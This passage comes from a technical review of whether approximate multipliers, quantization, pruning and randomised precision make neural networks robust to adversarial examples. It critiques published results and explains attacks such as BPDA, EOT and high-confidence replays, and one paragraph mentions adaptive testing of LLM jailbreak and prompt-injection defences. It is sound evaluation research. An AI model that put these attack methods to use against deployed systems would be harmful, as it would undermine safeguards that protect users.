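| HopSkipJump | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The first column averages 13%, so the 87% reduction that the paper claims for LeNet-5 evidently describes an unaware attacker.

Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump transferred worst in all three columns. Both tend to finish right at the boundary of f, where the linear model predicts that replays will fail. PGD, which keeps increasing the loss until it has used its budget, transferred best to the AMA5 network on MNIST.

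DeepFool and the Boundary Attack do not fit this pattern. Both also aim for the boundary, yet on MNIST they beat FGSM and JSMA against the AMA5 network. The settings might explain this, because implementations of DeepFool usually add a small overshoot, and a Boundary Attack that stops early leaves its inputs some way past the boundary. This is hard to check because the paper does not give the perturbation budgets or the number of images behind these tables.

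Guesmi and colleagues instead attribute these failures to the approximate model's higher confidence. Their multiplier inflates products most when the image closely matches a filter, which raises the score of the correct class. In a sample of 1,000 digits, fewer than 20% had a confidence above 0.8 on the exact network, compared with 74.5% on the approximate one. They argue that an attacker needs more noise to change a more confident answer.

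This is weaker evidence than it looks, because confidence here is a difference between output probabilities. With two classes, if one raw score is 1 higher than the other, the probabilities differ by 0.46. Doubling both scores raises that difference to 0.76 without moving the decision boundary.

The HEAP results also count against the explanation. HEAP overstates products in only 34% of cases, and it lowered the scores of important features in the researchers' heat maps instead of raising them. Its average relative error is about a third of AMA5's. Yet six of the eight attacks transferred to HEAP at rates within five percentage points of their rates on AMA5. If many replays fail mainly because the attacks stop near the boundary, moderate errors of either sign should block them, and this is roughly what happened for those six attacks.

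### Attacks through a substitute model

Guesmi and colleagues also attacked substitutes trained on the approximate classifier's outputs, but only for MNIST. Carlini-Wagner, PGD and HopSkipJump never succeeded. JSMA succeeded 13% of the time, FGSM 22%, DeepFool 25%, local search 26% and the Boundary Attack 27%.

PGD's success rate was 28% when the attack was computed on the exact network and replayed on the target, but 0% when it was computed on the substitute, even though the attacker using the substitute had queried the target. The 0% may be due as much to a poor substitute as to a strong defence.

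Oddly, the paper also reports that all eight attacks fooled the exact classifier 100% of the time when computed on a substitute for it. A separately trained network will have a slightly different decision boundary, so some of the barely misclassified Carlini-Wagner inputs should have failed. The paper does not explain this result, but perhaps the researchers ran the attack at high confidence or counted only inputs that had already fooled the exact classifier.

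A more direct test would have been to run the two label-only attacks, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, on the approximate classifier itself. Neither the 2021 paper nor its 2022 follow-up describes doing this. They report these attacks only as replays or against the substitute.

Slow simulation may explain why the test was not run, but the test was still feasible on LeNet-5. In the 2022 follow-up, one pass through a simulated LeNet-5 took 57 seconds, or 9 seconds with parallel processing. At 9 seconds per pass, an attack with 1,000 queries would take two and a half hours per digit, which is practical for a few dozen digits. AlexNet took 450 seconds per pass, so an attack with the same number of queries would take more than five days per image.

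### Milder changes of arithmetic

The follow-up compares the multiplier with two more common ways of saving energy, again on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | AMA5 multiplier | bfloat16 | 4-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38% | 100% | 60% | 61% |
| PGD | 31% | 100% | 74% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17% | 100% | 68% | 68% |

bfloat16 stopped nothing. Even the Carlini-Wagner inputs all transferred, so the rounding errors must have been smaller than the narrow margin by which those inputs fooled f. A company that moves a classifier like this one from single precision to bfloat16 should not expect even the appearance of robustness.

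The researchers trained the 4-bit networks separately and gave them a different architecture, so these attacks crossed between two different networks rather than two ways of running the same one. Despite these differences and their far coarser numbers, the 4-bit networks shared most of the exact network's adversarial examples. The AMA5 network shared only 17% to 38% of them, even though its weights were identical to the exact network's. Guesmi and colleagues suggest that quantization smooths the original boundary while their multiplier moves it irregularly, which would fit these results.

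In their 2022 survey, Armeniakos and colleagues presented approximate computing as a way to make networks more robust and reported that low-precision models generally resist attacks better than full-precision models with the same structure. They also repeated the claim that the AMA5 multiplier made LeNet-5 87.5% more robust against black-box attacks. That number comes from the substitute experiment, so it measures how often attacks computed on another model failed to transfer.

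### Pushing attacks past the boundary

If replays fail because attacks stop too early, an attacker who keeps going should do much better. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two larger classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, trained on ImageNet photographs.

They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and a relative of it called EAD. Both have a parameter k that plays the same part as k in the linear model. In a targeted attack, the loss is

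max( max of Z_i over all i ≠ t − Z_t, −k )

where Z_i is the raw score of class i and t is the class that the attacker wants. The loss stops falling only when the target class leads every other class by k. At k = 0 the attack can stop at the boundary, and larger values force it to go further.

The researchers rebuilt the defence with seven 8-bit integer multipliers instead of AMA5. They measured the correction rate, the share of adversarial inputs that the approximate network classifies correctly. Most of the approximations did fairly well on low- and medium-confidence inputs, but the correction rate fell below 20% at high confidence.

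They also tried using an approximate multiplier to detect attacks. They ran each input through the exact and the approximate network and flagged it if the labels differed. The results below are for one multiplier, with the Carlini-Wagner attack targeting the next most likely class.

| Network | k | Average L2 change to the image | Adversarial inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10 | 1.69 | 68% |
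| VGG16 | 70 | 7.43 | 7% |
| ResNet50 | 30 | 1.63 | 11% |
| ResNet50 | 140 | 9.22 | 0% |

At k = 70, the approximate VGG16 gave the same wrong answer as the exact one on 93% of the adversarial images. The approximate multiplier changed the label of 29% of ordinary photographs, about four times the rate for these strong adversarial images.

On VGG16, raising k from 10 to 70 made the perturbation 4.4 times as long, from an L2 norm of 1.69 to 7.43. This is far more than the 5% increase in the linear example, but the original perturbation was very small. On a standard 224-by-224 colour image, an L2 norm of 1.69 is a typical change of about 1 brightness level out of 255 per colour value, and 7.43 is about 5 levels. A value of k between 10 and 70 might also have been enough. On ResNet50, a perturbation of only 1.63 got 89% of the inputs past the alarm.

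Samavatian and colleagues did not test the AMA5 multiplier, whose errors may be larger or more irregular than those of the circuits they used. But they showed that an attacker can defeat several fixed approximations without knowing which multiplier the chip contains. They concluded that a defence should vary its approximation at random and adapt it to the model's confidence in each answer.

### When approximation makes a network easier to fool

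Every attack in the AMA5 replay tables had already succeeded on 100% of inputs against the exact network, so the approximate network could only match it or look more robust. The tables could not include inputs that fool the approximate network but not the exact one.

In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2021) used a design that can reveal whether approximation makes a network less robust. They computed attacks on the exact network at fixed budgets, with no knowledge of the approximation, and measured the accuracy of both networks on all the resulting images, including those that failed to fool the exact network. They tested LeNet-5 on MNIST with eight approximate 8-bit multipliers from a public library, discarding any that reduced accuracy on unattacked images below 90%.

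Several attacks did more damage to the approximate networks than to the exact one they were computed on. The losses below are in percentage points. BIM, the basic iterative method, applies FGSM repeatedly.

| Attack | Budget | Loss, exact network | Loss, an approximate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 0.05 | 1 | 23 |
| BIM, L∞ | 0.2 | 44 | 67 |
| PGD, L2 | 2 | 17 | 36 |
| Contrast reduction, L2 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 53 |

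The last row is the paper's main result. In the detailed accuracy figures, the worst approximate network scores 45% under this attack and 93% without it. The loss of 53 points therefore seems to be measured from the exact network's 98%, and the attack itself accounts for about 48 of those points.

Contrast reduction is a crude attack that fades the image towards grey without using gradients. It barely affected the exact network, so nothing specific to f was transferring to r. One possible cause of r's weakness is that fading turns a digit's black background grey. Many products that were zero then become nonzero, and the multiplier can make errors on them. Siddique and Hoque did not test this explanation. An attacker could have found the weakness by trying a few standard image distortions on the device.

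The effect of a multiplier also depended on the attack. In a preliminary test, one approximate multiplier made LeNet-5 more accurate than the exact version under replayed L∞ PGD but much less accurate under contrast reduction. Multipliers with smaller average errors generally gave better accuracy both with and without attacks, and the two best nearly matched the exact one. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the approximate networks performed so similarly to the exact one under gradient attacks that the researchers omitted the results.

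That last finding seems to conflict with the 12% to 38% transfer rates for AlexNet with AMA5. The main reason is probably the difference in multipliers. AMA5 is an extreme design chosen to introduce a lot of error, whereas the library circuits were chosen to preserve accuracy. The scoring also differs, since one experiment counts only inputs that fooled the exact network and the other counts every test image.

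*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) reports both gains and losses in robust accuracy with two other families of multiplier. On ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10, one design raised robust accuracy by as much as 10 points and another lowered it by as much as 30. The second design uses only three of the eight bits in each number, and it had already reduced ordinary accuracy from 93.5% to 86.2%.

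The small improvements in that paper deserve little weight. Several of the gains for LeNet-5 are 1.5625 percentage points, exactly 1/64, which suggests that the test set had 64 images and each of these gains was a single image. It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers computed the attacks on the exact networks or the approximate ones.

### Pruning and 8-bit arithmetic in brain-signal decoders

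Most of the studies above either replay attacks or attack the approximate network directly, so their results cannot separate a change in robustness from a change in transfer. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) measured both for more ordinary kinds of compression in two small networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, which use electrical signals from the scalp to classify which of four movements a person is imagining. The data came from nine people, and the researchers trained each model with three random seeds.

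They pruned the smallest weights and then fine-tuned the remaining ones. Separately, they simulated 8-bit integer (INT8) arithmetic, either by quantizing the trained network or by training it further with quantization switched on. They attacked every version directly with PGD, using 20 steps and five random restarts, and also transferred attacks between the compressed and full-precision versions.

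To score the replays they used transfer efficiency, the share of the direct attack's damage that a replayed attack achieves:

TE = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct)

The A terms are the target's accuracy with no attack, under the replayed attack and under the direct attack. A value of 1 means the replayed attack reduces accuracy as much as the direct attack. The results below are for a budget of 0.005.

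| Network | Version | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, direct PGD | TE from full precision | TE to full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% | – | – |
| EEGNet | 50% pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| EEGNet | INT8, quantized afterwards | 57.42% | 22.57% | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| EEGNet | INT8, quantized in training | 57.45% | 22.52% | 0.995 | 0.997 |
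| ShallowConvNet | Full precision | 57.73% | 42.39% | – | – |
| ShallowConvNet | 50% pruned | 57.47% | 42.12% | 0.897 | 0.904 |
| ShallowConvNet | INT8, quantized afterwards | 57.60% | 42.08% | 0.979 | 0.996 |

Pruning half the weights weakened transfer in both directions but left accuracy under direct attack within a point of the original. A tester who only replayed attacks on the pruned network would therefore have overestimated its robustness. The INT8 versions stayed close to full precision on both measures.

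The error would have been small, though. For EEGNet, a transfer efficiency of 0.963 means that the pruned network scored only about 1.3 points higher under the replayed attack than under the direct one. The effect appeared in all nine people, both networks and both directions, but it was much smaller than the collapse in transfer with the AMA5 multiplier. Fine-tuning also changed the remaining weights, so the effect isn't purely due to removing weights.

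The gradients fit this account. The average cosine between the input gradients of the full-precision and pruned networks was 0.921 for EEGNet and 0.901 for ShallowConvNet, compared with 0.998 and 0.996 for the networks quantized afterwards. PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient component, and the signs agreed 86% and 85% of the time after pruning, compared with 99% and 98% after quantization. Rehman and Shafique do not claim that misaligned gradients cause the weaker transfer, because the link was not consistent across people within each condition.

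EEGNet pruned by 70% had 24.01% accuracy under direct PGD, higher than any other version of EEGNet tested. But its accuracy with no attack was 25.96%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so the attack had almost no accuracy left to remove.

All of the INT8 results above come from a simulation. To check them on real hardware, the researchers exported the quantized models to TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference engine, and ran them on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. On attacked inputs, the simulation and the device gave the same label 97.8% of the time for EEGNet and 95.0% for ShallowConvNet. Accuracy under attack differed by only 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, respectively, because the individual disagreements mostly cancelled out. Two implementations can therefore have nearly the same accuracy and still label a few percent of inputs differently.

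The check covers one seed, and TensorRT fell back to full precision where it needed to. EEGNet kept one convolution in full precision, which may have helped the agreement. ShallowConvNet ran its main computations in INT8 and agreed slightly less often. The inputs came from attacks on the simulation, so the device's accuracy under them is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. But these attacks did almost as much damage on the device as in the simulation, so 8-bit arithmetic gave these decoders no real protection, even against an attacker without access to the hardware.

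## When an attack that knows the implementation fails for the wrong reason

A tester who attacks r directly avoids the main weakness of a replay test, but a direct attack can also fail when r is not robust. Most attacks follow a gradient, and if that gradient is zero or points the wrong way, the attack fails even when an adversarial input is close by. This is called gradient masking, and inexact arithmetic can easily cause it.

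### How a gradient disappears

Suppose a device rounds every pixel, a number between 0 and 1, to the nearest quarter before classifying the image. A pixel of 0.30 rounds to 0.25, and still does if it is raised to 0.31, so the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel is zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack returns the original image. Yet raising the pixel to 0.38 changes the rounded value to 0.5, which may change the label.

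Strictly speaking, this problem arises on every digital computer, because outputs change in tiny jumps. Software libraries avoid it by differentiating the formulas of f and evaluating the result in the machine's arithmetic. The "gradient of r" in a published attack is therefore the gradient of some smooth substitute for r, and the attacker can choose the substitute.

A gradient can also vanish because the network is too sure of its answer. With two classes and a margin of m between their raw scores, the usual loss is

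L = ln(1 + e^(−m))

and its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). At m = 2 the slope is −0.12. At m = 110 it is about −10⁻⁴⁸, which single precision rounds to zero. Now multiply both of a network's class scores by 55. No label changes on any input, so the adversarial examples are exactly the same as before, but an input with a margin of 2 now has a margin of 110 and an attack that follows this loss cannot start. An attacker can get around this by reducing the margin itself, as Carlini-Wagner does.

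In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sort the causes into three groups. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. They note that designers can cause this unintentionally. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computations. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, which an attacker has to average over.

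### The warning signs

Their 2018 paper also lists five symptoms of masked gradients, and testers still rely on these checks. Each is a result that a properly working attack should not produce:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD.
- An attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
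- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not bring a higher success rate.

Carlini and colleagues included these in their 2019 checklist and added others. Accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing when the budget is large. Doubling the iterations should not help the attack. If it does, the attack had not finished. They also want testers to compare attacks image by image, since an average can hide images on which only the weaker attack succeeded. They warn that a completely ineffective defence could still pass every check.

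Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined, is a coarse form of quantization that replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under direct attack at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Their published results also contained a sign that the direct attack was faulty, because inputs computed on a different network and replayed on theirs cut accuracy further, to 67%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner built a better direct attack that reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

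Poor attack settings can produce similar symptoms even when the gradients are fine. Askarizadeh and colleagues tested budgets of up to 2 but gave PGD only 50 steps of size 0.01. If that size is absolute, the attack can move at most 0.5 from its starting point, whatever the budget. If the size is a fraction of the budget, the attack can move at most half the budget.

### Direct attacks on the AMA5 multiplier

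Guesmi and colleagues (2021) gave an attacker full access to the approximate LeNet-5 and its gradients. They had to emulate the multiplier in software, and each adversarial example took five to six days on a consumer processor and graphics card. They therefore ran only DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, on a small, unspecified number of random digits. The average L2 distance to an adversarial example was 5.12 larger than for the exact network with DeepFool and 1.23 larger with Carlini-Wagner. They concluded that an attacker needs substantially more noise to fool the approximate network.

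The distance to the nearest adversarial example does not depend on the attack used, and an attack can only overestimate it. So if both attacks ran on the same digits, the smaller distance is the better estimate. The reported averages imply that DeepFool's distances, compared with Carlini-Wagner's, were 3.89 worse on the approximate network than on the exact one. This suggests that DeepFool was missing closer adversarial examples on the approximate network.

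The paper plots the distances without listing them, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It reports that the attacks on the approximate network lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the images by a further 7.8 decibels for DeepFool and 4 for Carlini-Wagner. These correspond to L2 distances 2.5 and 1.6 times as large. Together with the differences above, they suggest that the distance rose from about 3.5 to 8.6 for DeepFool and from about 2.1 to 3.3 for Carlini-Wagner. (The paper also says that the squared error grew sixfold for Carlini-Wagner and threefold for DeepFool, but the decibel figures imply the reverse.)

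Carlini and colleagues point out that the median distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9. If the estimate is roughly right, DeepFool changed its images about as much as replacing each digit with a different one would. This may be because DeepFool sets the length of each step by dividing the margin by the length of the gradient, so a gradient that is too small makes the step too long. Carlini-Wagner penalises distance throughout its search and can reduce it after overshooting, so its figure of 1.23 is more credible.

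### A robust accuracy that cannot be right

For their 2022 follow-up, Guesmi and colleagues built a smaller multiplier for bfloat16 numbers out of the same AMA5 adders. (This is different from ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic, which did not stop any replayed attacks.) The smaller circuit and parallel processing made simulation faster, so they could attack it directly with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD. They used images that the exact networks classified correctly, and reported these accuracies for the approximate networks:

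| Dataset | L∞ budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | up to 80% | up to 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 80% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 0.06 | – | 90% |

The MNIST figures cannot be the network's true robust accuracy. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so with a budget of 0.5 an attacker can set every pixel of any image to exactly 0.5. A black pixel goes up by 0.5, a white one comes down by 0.5, and everything else moves less. Every image in the test set can therefore become the same grey square. The network gives that square a single label, say "3", and this is wrong for every image that was not a 3. Hence

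R ≤ share of the test images that belong to the commonest class

MNIST has ten classes of similar size, so the limit is about a tenth. No multiplier can raise it, because the argument requires only that the network always give the same answer to the same input. Carlini and colleagues had already described this limit in general terms in 2019.

If the test images were a normal mix of digits, at least 75 of the 85 percentage points therefore measure the failure of the attack. Guesmi and colleagues do not draw this inference from their published numbers, and they don't give the size or class mix of their sample. But 85% would be possible only if at least 85% of the images showed the same digit.

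The grey square is not a realistic attack, since a person could not read the digit either. A budget of 0.5 is far too large for a sensible threat model, but it is useful for checking whether an attack works.

PGD also did worse than FGSM, by 5 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. PGD can reach every image that FGSM can, so this too suggests, indirectly, that the iterative attack was getting stuck. But all the figures are multiples of 5, which would fit samples of 20 images, so the gaps may be only one image on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10.

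The researchers report that the images that stayed correctly classified at every budget had input gradients of almost zero, and they explain that the attack takes no step where the gradient is zero. They present this as part of how the multiplier protects the network. But the same paper says that an attacker with an unlimited noise budget can always cause a misclassification eventually. If so, these images have adversarial versions that PGD did not find.

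The grey-square argument does not apply at a budget of 0.06 (about 15 of the 255 brightness levels), but the CIFAR-10 figure is still hard to believe. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested a well-known adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, it kept 47% accuracy at 0.031, about half that budget. For the figure to be right, an AlexNet with no such training would have to keep 90% accuracy at 0.06 just because its multiplications are inexact. Starting with correctly classified images makes high accuracy easier to keep, but probably not by that much.

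### How to attack without a reliable gradient

The standard remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced. The attacker runs the real implementation forwards to get its true outputs, but calculates the gradient backwards through a smooth function that resembles it. For an approximate multiplier, the obvious choice is exact multiplication. Each step of the attack would then go as follows:

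1. Run the current image through r and record the scores and the values inside the network.
2. Calculate the margin from r's scores.
3. Work backwards through the layers with f's exact multiplications, using the recorded values, to get a direction for each pixel.
4. Take a small step in that direction, bring the image back within the budget, and check whether r now gets it wrong.

The gradient's direction is only approximately right, so the attack usually needs more steps. But since r checks every image, errors in the gradient cannot produce a false success.

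An attacker who uses the smooth function in the forward pass as well as the backward pass is computing the attack on f and replaying it. Athalye and colleagues found that this failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective than BPDA against another. The poor replay results for the AMA5 multiplier therefore don't predict how well it would withstand BPDA.

Guesmi and colleagues accept that such an attack should be possible. They say that the multiplier's effect on the gradient is hard to model, but that the same input always produces the same errors, so an attacker could define a surrogate function for the gradient. They also list determinism as a weakness of quantized networks that attackers can exploit, although their own multiplier is just as deterministic.

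The attack would be computationally feasible. The parallel LeNet-5 simulation takes 9 seconds per pass, so 40 steps would take about six minutes per digit, and a hundred digits would take ten hours. The backward pass adds little time because it uses ordinary fast arithmetic. For AlexNet, 40 steps would take five hours per image.

Nobody appears to have published a surrogate-gradient attack on this multiplier. That is weak evidence that it works as a defence, because few researchers test other people's defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, one tested existing defences.

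A tester can also use attacks that don't need gradients. Score-based attacks may fail if the scores saturate or the system hides them. Label-only attacks avoid that problem but need many more queries. Random search is the simplest check, but Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples per image, and at 9 seconds per sample on the emulator, 200,000 samples would take three weeks. The emulator's slowness is an obstacle for the tester here, but it would not hinder an attacker who owned the chip.

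The third option is to replay inputs that fool f by a wide margin, as Samavatian and colleagues did against other approximate multipliers. This does not use the gradient of r. It also worked against a detector that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied, which flags adversarial images by their distances to neighbouring data points. High-confidence examples evaded the detector even when the attacker had computed them on the original classifier without knowing about the detector.

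### The record of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six transformed the image in several ways, including reducing the number of brightness levels, much as low-precision hardware might. Treating this step as if it did nothing in the backward pass was enough to defeat it. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training.

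Defense-GAN, the partly broken one, is a close parallel to approximate hardware because errors in its implementation disrupt an attack that would work on the mathematical version. It replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce, and then classifies the result. In theory this gives no robustness, because the generator can produce adversarial images too, and a perfect search would return them unchanged. The real search is imperfect and alters them, so the attack does not work reliably in practice. A second attack, using BPDA, took these errors into account and succeeded 45% of the time, so they gave only partial protection.

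Later researchers did try adaptive attacks on their own defences, but the attacks were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops stronger attacks on thirteen published defences. In most cases the method was to write a loss function that gradient descent could reduce, choose a way to minimise it, and revise both after seeing what went wrong. The paper says that some versions of the underlying techniques may improve robustness, and it explicitly does not claim that the techniques are worthless.

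Nasr and colleagues make a similar case for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They argue that defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text a model reads) should be tested against attackers who adapt to them.

This record is a good reason to distrust an unusually high score, but it does not show that any particular approximate multiplier fails.

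### How much of the robustness could be real

Some of the AMA5 multiplier's added robustness may be genuine. The best evidence is that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed larger changes on the approximate network, even though it works on raw scores and so should not be stopped by saturated probabilities. If the estimated increase from 2.1 to 3.3 is accurate, an attacker would need a change about 60% larger, a useful gain from a circuit that also saves energy. But the estimate comes from a few digit images and an attack that took days per image, so the researchers may have had little chance to tune the attack. A better attack could only lower the figure for the approximate network.

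The 2022 paper adds a little to the argument from confidence by showing that the images that resisted attack had large gaps between their raw scores, not just between their probabilities. But a multiplier that inflates products may also make the scores change more steeply with the input, and the boundary is further away only if the gap grows faster than its slope.

They compare the effect to defences that add random noise and come with a mathematical guarantee. Those guarantees depend on running the network many times for each answer, with fresh noise each time. The AMA5 circuit makes the same errors every time it receives the same image, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

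Results with other approximate multipliers give little support for a general effect. Askarizadeh and colleagues found no improvement on LeNet-5 for any of their six designs at L∞ budgets of 0.15 or more, and one design lost 10.9 points at a budget of 0.25.

A small experiment could settle most of the question for LeNet-5. A tester would attack the approximate network on a hundred digits with BPDA, a label-only attack and high-confidence replays, and keep the smallest successful change for each digit. They would then attack the exact network equally hard on the same digits and compare the distances. They should also confirm that more iterations don't shrink the distances and that accuracy falls to about 10% at an L∞ budget of 0.5.

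A control would help separate masking from real robustness. The tester could multiply the exact network's class scores by a constant so that its confidence matched the approximate network's. This would not change its labels, so its true robustness would stay the same. If PGD did much worse against this control than against the original exact network, then high confidence alone can produce the effect. The tester could also compare the exact and approximate networks using attacks that work equally well on the control and the original. If the approximate network's adversarial examples were still further from the digits than the exact network's, the approximate multiplier would probably have moved the boundary away from the digits.

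## Implementations that vary from run to run

An approximate multiplier's errors are fixed, so what an attacker learns about a secret design from one query still holds for the next. Other implementations change between queries. A device might pick a number format at random for each input, or vary its approximations at random, as Samavatian and colleagues recommended. A GPU might add the same numbers in a different order because another program is running on it at the same time.

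For each query, the system draws ω from a distribution Ω and runs the implementation r_ω. An aware attacker knows Ω and can run r_ω for any ω on their own machine, but does not know which ω the target will draw. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes the same assumption for randomised defences. If a device draws ω only once, at the factory or when it starts up, its implementation is secret but fixed from then on, and an attacker can use queries to identify it.

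### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who computes x′ on a single draw has the same problem as one who replays attacks from f, because the next draw may classify x′ correctly. The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for an input that does well on average over the draws:

maximise, over x′ in B(x), E over ω of [ L(r_ω(x′), y) ]

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step, the attacker therefore draws K values of ω, computes a gradient for each, and moves in the mean direction:

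g = (1/K) · [ ∇L(r_ω₁(x′), y) + … + ∇L(r_ω_K(x′), y) ]

If the individual gradients are unusable, the attacker can replace each one with a BPDA gradient.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to fool classifiers with physical objects. In their work, ω stands for the viewpoint, lighting and camera noise. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface pattern and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in 2. They did not know the true distribution of lighting and printing errors, so they optimised over a rough model of it. An attacker who knows only roughly how often a chip uses each number format could do the same.

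They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Randomness can therefore provide some real robustness, since one x′ has to fool many functions at once. The amount depends on how much those functions disagree.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that two randomised image defences provided very little robustness. The first randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0%. The second defence randomly switched off artificial neurons, and its designers had tested it only with single gradient steps. Averaging ten gradients per step also reduced its accuracy to 0%, at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

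### One try or many

When the output varies, the same adversarial input x′ can succeed on one query and fail on another. Let p be the probability that the system classifies x′ correctly on one query. The attack success rate depends on p, how many tries the attacker gets, and how many of them must succeed. The last column assumes p = 0.9 and independent draws.

| What counts as success | Probability | If p = 0.9 |
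|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer on a single try | 1 − p | 10% |
| At least one wrong answer in ten tries | 1 − p¹⁰ | 65% |
| Ten wrong answers in ten tries | (1 − p)¹⁰ | almost 0% |
| Some possible draw gives a wrong answer | 1 if p < 1, otherwise 0 | 100% |

A single try is the right measure if a failed attempt gets the attacker caught. Someone uploading malware to a filter can usually try again, so the second row is more realistic for them. A guarantee has to hold for the worst draw. The ten-out-of-ten rule is far stricter than most attackers need, but meeting it shows that the defence is broken under any of these measures. The attack on random resizing met it for every image, and the attack on random switching-off met it for more than 90%.

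Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that repeated tries make a randomised defence worse than the same defence with its random seed fixed. If p is the probability that the randomised version classifies a given input correctly, both versions have the same expected accuracy on one try, the average of p over the test inputs. After N tries at the same input, the probability that the randomised version has been correct every time is pᴺ, which is lower than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. The fixed version repeats its first answer, so further tries don't lower its accuracy. They confirmed this for randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, using an attacker who only resubmitted the same image.

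Lucas and colleagues also attacked a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Three alternating patterns did as well as fresh noise. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The 21 points gained by varying the noise may be due more to the attack's weakness than to real robustness, because an attacker who knows that there are three patterns can average over all three exactly.

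Randomness hinders attackers who have only query access. They can send the same query M times and average the answers, but each step of the attack then takes M times as many queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging weakens randomised defences even when the total number of queries stays the same. The paper's own defence, which adds noise inside the network, still kept some of its advantage.

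Testers can also use too few draws. In *DRIFT* (2025), raising the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered the measured robust accuracy of a randomised image defence by about 6 percentage points at the smallest budget and by about 19 at larger ones. At the largest budget, more than 6 points of the drop came from the increase from 10 to 20, so even 20 draws may have been too few.

Scoring an attack on a single draw can bias the result too. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, accepts an input as adversarial after one wrong answer, which may be due to chance, so it may pass over an input that fools the system more often. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) changed it to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy, which made the attack stronger. Scoring on a single draw can also understate robustness. *Memory Efficient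 Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) re-tested another attack's finished images on fresh draws and found substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported. Its own procedure finishes the attack, then tests the saved images on 50 new draws.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that testers should judge a randomised classifier by its average output over many draws, which is nearly deterministic. This suits a product that averages its outputs before returning a result. For a device that runs each input only once, testers need one of the measures in the table.

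### Random precision in speech recognition

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) defend speech recognition systems by randomly choosing a number format for each recording from single precision (FP32), half precision (FP16) and bfloat16 (BF16). Current hardware supports all three, and the defence needs no retraining.

Normal accuracy hardly changed for most of the models tested. The exception was an encoder-decoder model trained in FP16, whose word error rate on clean English recordings doubled from 2.9% to 5.8% when it ran in BF16.

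The attacks added quiet noise to a recording to make the model transcribe a sentence the attacker chose. The table gives the share of 100 English recordings that produced exactly that sentence. The attacker computed each attack in the format named in the first column, which is also the format used to train the model.

| Model and attack format | Run in FP32 | Run in FP16 | Run in BF16 | Random format |
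|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, FP32 | 100% | 72% | 17% | 61% |
| Encoder-decoder, BF16 | 2% | 2% | 100% | 36% |
| Transformer, FP32 | 100% | 65% | 43% | 69% |
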